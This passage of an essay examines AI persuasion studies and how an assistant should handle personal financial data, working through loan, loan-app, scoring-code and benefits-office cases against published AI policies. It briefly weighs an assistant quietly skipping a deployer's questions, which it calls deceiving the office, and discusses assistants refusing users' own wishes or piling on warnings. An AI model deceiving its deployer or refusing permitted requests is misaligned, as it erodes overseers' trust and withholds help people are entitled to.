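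Other changes had much larger effects. Telling the model to fill its argument with facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Training smaller open models to choose persuasive replies added 2.3 points. However, the facts instruction made one version of GPT-4o less accurate. Its claims were accurate 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% under the others.

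The 81% rise in odds and the half-point result differ partly because they measure different things. If 30% of people would have moved towards a human opponent's side, an 81% rise in the odds brings that to about 44%. This is the share of people who moved, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far opinion moved on average. The 81% also compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had before it was given the data.

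The settings differed too. Salvi and colleagues ran short debates in fixed stages, where an opponent learns little about the other person unless given the information. In a free conversation of up to ten turns, people say what they think and why, so extra facts may be largely redundant. Salvi and colleagues also spread 900 people over a dozen conditions, so their estimate is rough. The margin of error on the 81% ran from 26% to 161%, so the true effect could be modest. I would put more weight on the larger study, which found that personal details make an argument slightly more persuasive.

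In both experiments, paid volunteers discussed public questions, and the personal data covered their demographics and opinions but not their bank balances. Neither experiment involved people short of money or anything to buy. Someone who has just missed a rent payment might respond quite differently to an offer of credit, and there is no reason to assume the effect would be as small.

Personal data also helps sellers choose whom to approach and when. These experiments exclude that advantage because the researchers assigned people to conversations at random. Lenders make those choices, as Ru and Schoar's card issuers did. An assistant connected to customers' bank accounts could tell which of them run out of money on the 24th of the month, and a lender could offer them a loan on the 25th, when they would need very little persuasion.

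## How an AI assistant should handle the choice

An assistant may use the information it holds to benefit its user or a lender, depending on who deployed it and partly on the rules of the company that made it.

### What the published rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow it. The document ranks instructions in this order: a few rules that nobody can override, OpenAI's own settings, the instructions of the developer (a business that builds a product on the model), and the user's instructions. OpenAI has revised the document twice since October 2025, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers, and none concerns privacy.

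Under the rules on access, an assistant acting for someone should use as little access as the task needs, and if wider access would substantially improve the result, it has to ask first. Before passing on sensitive data, it should consider how sensitive the data is, whether the recipient is trustworthy, what side effects the action might have, and whether the user's request covers sharing it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gives their income and Social Security number and asks whether they qualify for the earned income tax credit, a US tax benefit for low-paid workers. The assistant finds a website that offers an instant check if it sends both. OpenAI wants it to ignore that site, answer from the income alone, and point the user to official guidance.

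Third parties get less protection. The assistant must not give out private information about people on request, but it may process material the user supplies, and it should assume the user has the right to supply it. It may therefore turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. By the same reasoning, a user could paste in her payment messages, including any that name her sister.

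The rules on manipulation are narrower still. OpenAI forbids persuasion tailored to change the political views of a particular person or group. It also forbids the assistant to pursue its own agenda or push users towards paid plans for OpenAI's benefit. OpenAI has no equally specific rule against tailoring a message to get someone to take a loan, only a general commitment that nobody may use the models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy.

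Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, sets rules for individuals and businesses that build on Claude, with added requirements for uses that pose a higher risk to individuals. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists finance as one of these high-risk areas. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy and Identity Rights Violations*, a version of the policy banned collecting or soliciting private information, such as health data, without permission. The effect of such a ban depends largely on what counts as permission, especially for people named in someone else's messages.

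Research on assistants has tended to treat the two sides of the problem separately. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an early survey by Gabriel and colleagues, covers privacy in its part on people's relations with their assistants, and equity and access in its part on society. Someone with little data on file faces both problems at once, and the published rules give little help. OpenAI's rules explain how to limit an assistant's access, but not how much it should ask of someone when too little is known about her. They also give little guidance on a developer who wants too much information.

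### Four cases

Here are four cases where this matters. In the first, a newcomer without a credit file wants a loan, and the assistant could read 24 months of her bank transactions or ask her for three figures. In the second, a user asks whether to let a loan app read her messages and contacts. In the third, a developer wants code that scores borrowers from their text messages. In the fourth, a lender or benefits office deploys the assistant and tells it to get more information from applicants than the decision requires.

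IFC, Nopper, Robinson + Yu and Aggarwal were writing about lending and credit scores, so the table extends their arguments to assistants:

| Case | IFC | Nopper | Robinson + Yu | Aggarwal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer wants a loan | Read the transactions if she agrees | Ask for three figures and don't store them | Ask for three figures | Work out whether she can afford the loan |
| App wants messages and contacts | Share messages if she agrees and someone audits the lender | Share neither | Offer payment records only | Check the price first |
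| Developer wants scoring code | Write it and test it for bias | Decline, or limit who can see the scores | Write it for payment messages only | Add a check on affordability |
| Deployer wants more than it needs | Ask only with real consent | Refuse to draw it out | Drop the needless questions | Refuse if the answers could raise the price |

### A newcomer who wants a loan

Suppose the newcomer is a warehouse worker who arrived two years ago and wants $2,000 for a used car. The assistant asks for her take-home pay in an ordinary month ($2,300), her pay in the worst month of the past year ($2,050), and what she has to spend each month ($1,950). The monthly payment on a loan is

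payment = *L* · *i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)^(−*n*))

where *L* is the amount, *i* the monthly interest rate and *n* the number of months. At 22% a year, the average price of the Upstart loans described earlier, she would pay $187 a month over one year. She has $350 to spare in an ordinary month but only $100 in the worst one, so a bad month would leave her $87 short. Over two years the payment falls to $104, which she could almost manage even in the worst month, but the total interest rises from $246 to $490.

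She gets a specific and useful answer from three figures. Her transactions could improve it, because people forget annual bills and underestimate what they spend. The two-year loan misses her worst-month budget by only $4, so a small error in her figures would change the answer. The assistant could explain why more detail would help and offer to read the last three months of transactions. Supporters of fuller records lose little by starting with the three figures, since the assistant can ask for more. OpenAI's rule on wider access would work the same way.

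However, reading her transactions would not solve her problem, because the lender lacks information about her and what the assistant learns does not change her credit file. Some of the best help needs no personal data. The assistant can tell her that some lenders base decisions on bank data, that a secured card would build a credit file, and which documents to collect. If a lender wants six months of statements, she can send them directly to the lender without giving the assistant a copy.

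### An app that wants messages and contacts

Suppose a user in Nairobi wants to borrow 5,000 shillings and asks whether to give a loan app the two permissions it requests. The assistant can tell her plainly that she should refuse access to her contacts, since none of the four views gives it a reason to recommend sharing them. Lenders can judge risk without contacts and mainly use them to pressure late payers. Google also bars loan apps in its Play Store from reading contacts, so an app that asks for them probably came from outside the store or is breaking its rules.

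Deciding whether to share her messages is harder, because they may be the only evidence that she earns a steady income. But the permission would let the lender read her whole inbox, including texts from her clinic and her sister. The assistant can suggest asking whether the lender will accept a payment statement instead. If she goes ahead, she can switch off the permission after the lender decides, though this won't erase anything the lender has already copied. The assistant should also tell her that if the lender charges 15% for 27 days, as the Kenyan lender in Chen and colleagues' study did, she would have to repay 5,750 shillings.

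On financial matters, OpenAI wants its models to give information instead of the definitive advice a licensed professional would give, and to suggest such a professional where appropriate. What an app can do with a contact list is a matter of fact, so the assistant can tell her that and leave the decision about borrowing to her. An assistant that followed OpenAI's guidance mechanically could easily give her a less useful answer, with a list of pros and cons and advice to see a financial adviser about a loan of roughly $40.

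### A developer who wants scoring code

The views differ most on whether to help the developer. Nopper would probably want the assistant to decline, because the score creates a new record that others may use against the borrower. Supporters of fuller records would want it to help, because the lender may turn away borrowers who have no score.

Refusing would achieve little, because any competent programmer can write the logistic regression that many lenders use, and whoever writes it instead may copy the whole inbox to a server. That argument needs a limit, because it could excuse helping with almost anything. It carries some weight here because a repayment score can help people whom lenders now refuse, but none for code that texts a late payer's relatives, which would not benefit borrowers.

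The assistant can therefore write code that exposes less personal data. The program would compute the score on the phone, open only messages from banks and M-Pesa, and discard the names. Since such models need few inputs, the score would probably lose little accuracy. The assistant should explain these choices to the developer, who might otherwise discover them when the product fails unexpectedly.

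OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. The assistant can still ask questions whose answers change the code, such as which country the lender works in, how long it keeps refused applicants' data, and whether an applicant can send a statement instead. Kenya's data protection law, for example, gives the developer a good reason not to access the rest of the inbox.

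The developer may also want help preparing the training data. An assistant could now do most of the labelling that Kenyan teams have done by hand. OpenAI's exception for user-supplied material seems to allow this, because classifying text is one of the permitted tasks. But the borrowers and the people who texted them are not in the conversation, and the assistant cannot check what they agreed to. It can at least ask the developer to mask names and remove unrelated messages first.

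The code could also report results separately for men and women, as IFC wants. To address Aggarwal's concern about affordability, it could compare each repayment with what the borrower usually has left at the end of the month and flag any loan that would take most of it.

### A deployer that wants more than it needs

Suppose a benefits office uses an assistant to take applications for a heating grant, which depends on income and the number of people in the home. The office also tells the assistant to keep applicants chatting and find out about their relationships, holidays and gifts from relatives. A friendly chatbot might get fuller answers to such questions than a welfare official would.

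All four views count against this. IFC relies on consent, and an applicant who thinks she is just chatting has not consented to an investigation. By assumption, Robinson + Yu would find the extra answers unnecessary. Nopper would expect them to hurt the applicant later, and Aggarwal would expect a lender to use them to work out how much she would put up with.

The published rules are weakest here. Under the Model Spec, the office is the developer, and its instructions outrank the applicant's. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects those who restrict users too heavily to lose business to competitors. A benefits office has no competitors, and someone with a thin record has few lenders to choose from, so this safeguard fails the people who need it most. OpenAI's rule against misleading users does not fill the gap, because a developer can explicitly override it. The bans on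 political manipulation and on the assistant pursuing its own agenda don't clearly apply either.

The assistant must also obey the law, so the same instruction could be unacceptable in Kenya or the European Union but harder to challenge in the United States, where the rules are now weaker. Anthropic's policy could restrain the office more directly because it binds the office as a customer, but applicants would have to know about the policy to complain about a breach.

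An assistant given this instruction could obey, quietly skip the extra questions, or ask them openly. Skipping them deceives the office, and it could cause the application to fail if staff treat a blank answer as a refusal to cooperate. Asking openly is better. The assistant would first collect what the grant requires, then explain that the office also wants to know about relatives and gifts, and say whether the applicant has to answer. If the office forbids this explanation, the assistant should decline to ask those questions and tell the applicant that it can't help with part of the process.

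The assistant often can't tell what information an office needs. A question about who lives in the home may sound intrusive, but the answer may determine the size of the grant, and a question about gender may help the office check for bias. A workable test is whether the office will let the assistant give the reason for each question, since an office with a good reason can usually state it without harm. Fraud checks are the main exception because explaining them in detail could help people evade them, but the office can still say that a question helps prevent fraud.

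### Five questions

The cases suggest a sequence of questions that an assistant could work through, mostly without bothering the user:

1. *Is missing information what blocks this person, and who is missing it?* The warehouse worker's lender lacked information, so giving more to the assistant would not have got her the loan. For a family that can't afford heating, a fuller record solves nothing, and the assistant should look at grants, prices and payment plans.
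2. *What is the least that would remove the block?* This was three figures for the worker, and payment messages for the Nairobi lender.
3. *Who will hold it, and for how long?* The assistant should count itself and its maker, particularly if the conversation goes into a memory that the user may struggle to clear.
4. *Can she withdraw it?* Switching off a permission stops further reading, but nobody can recall a contact list that a debt collector has copied. The less reversible the disclosure, the stronger the reason for it has to be.
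5. *What happens to someone who declines?* If the lender accepts a statement instead, her agreement to share more means something. If refusing means she gets no loan, the assistant should look for other lenders before treating her agreement as settling the matter.

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can settle or simplify the later ones. If missing information isn't the problem, the assistant has no reason to ask for any. If a figure she has already mentioned is enough to help, the questions about storage become much easier to answer.

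A simple calculation shows how to weigh the second question against the third and fourth. Suppose getting the loan is worth *B* to her, and sharing a further record raises her chance of approval by Δ*p*. Sharing it also creates a chance *q* of harm that would cost her *H*. On these terms, sharing is worthwhile if

Δ*p* · *B* > *q* · *H*

Suppose the loan is worth $200 to her, and each kind of data she shares carries a 1% chance of harm costing $1,500, for an expected harm of $15. If six months of bank records raise her chance of approval from 10% to 60%, the expected gain is $100 and she should probably share them. If sharing her messages as well raises it from 60% to 65%, the expected gain is only $10 and she should probably keep them private.

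Nobody has good estimates of *q*, and the lenders who estimate Δ*p* also want the data. The formula is still useful because the assistant can use it to consider what each *additional* record adds. It also shows why people with thin files have more reason to share a first additional record than people with full files, for whom Δ*p* is small from the start.

The calculation leaves out other applicants. If assistants advise every low-risk user to share her bank records, they will speed up the unravelling described earlier. An assistant can't fairly ask one user to give up a cheaper loan for the sake of strangers, but it can suggest that she prove only one fact, such as a minimum income, if the lender will accept that. If many people did this, lenders would have less reason to expect full bank records from everyone.

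### When caution leaves people out

One objection is that a cautious assistant will serve people with little data on record worst. A user with a linked bank account and a long history with the assistant gets advice fitted to her life, while someone whose money is in M-Pesa, or who has only just started using the assistant, gets general tips. Gilman and Green's warning about too much privacy applies to assistants as well as governments. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI to be "freely available so that more people can use it", but that access is worth less if some of them get only vague answers.

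Some of the published rules could make this worse. Advice to consult a professional is easy to follow for someone who already has an accountant, but someone who can't afford one may get no further help. OpenAI also tells its models to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, which avoids trivial questions. If a model extends that assumption to people's circumstances, it will tell someone like Nguyen to check her credit score. Asking whether she has a credit file would prevent this.

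The objection is right about vague answers, but an assistant can collect little data and still answer directly. The warehouse worker gave three figures and learned what she would pay and what would happen in her worst month. An assistant that knew more about her but only recommended an adviser would have helped her less. The tests with invented biographies also suggest that more background doesn't reliably produce better answers.

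The objection is stronger when a few figures can't describe someone's finances. A market trader's income may change every day, and she may find it easier to send a payment statement than to answer ten questions in a second language. She could need to share quite a lot of data just to remove the block, and the assistant should say so and accept it. A rule that always preferred fewer records would make more work for the people with the least time for it.

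Researchers could measure how much this matters by having an assistant advise volunteers twice, once from a year of their transactions and once from a few figures. Financial counsellors could then compare the two sets of advice without knowing which was which. If the advice from a few figures were much worse for people with irregular incomes, the assistant should ask them for more data at the start.

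### Who decides what to share

The other objection is that an assistant that limits what people share makes a decision that belongs to them. A user who has heard the risks and wants the assistant to read all 24 months may value her time more than her privacy. If it refuses, it treats her as less able to judge her own interests than a richer customer, whose bank already sees everything.

The five questions should therefore guide what the assistant asks for and recommends, but the assistant should not use them to overrule the user. If the warehouse worker says "just read everything", it should do so. OpenAI similarly allows its models to push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, while respecting the user's final decision. The assistant can mention the risk once, briefly, then do the work. Repeated warnings would be condescending, and OpenAI points out that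 people who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything automatically.

She has less authority over other people's information than over her own. The assistant can't read her bank statement without seeing her sister's payments, but it can count the money as income without storing the sister's name or mentioning her to a lender. The benefits applicant's position is different because the office chose the questions without her. If the assistant tells her what the office wants and why, she has a choice she would not otherwise have had.

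Most people will accept whatever the assistant suggests first, so a default influences them even if they can override it. Describing sharing as risky or convenient also steers them. A default of sharing less is easier to defend, since users can share more later but can't take back what they have already shared.

The reason for collecting data gradually weakens when waiting also does lasting harm. A tenant who faces eviction on Friday may lose her home while the assistant collects figures one at a time. If a complete bank statement would get an emergency grant approved today, the assistant should tell her so at once and explain in a sentence who will see it.
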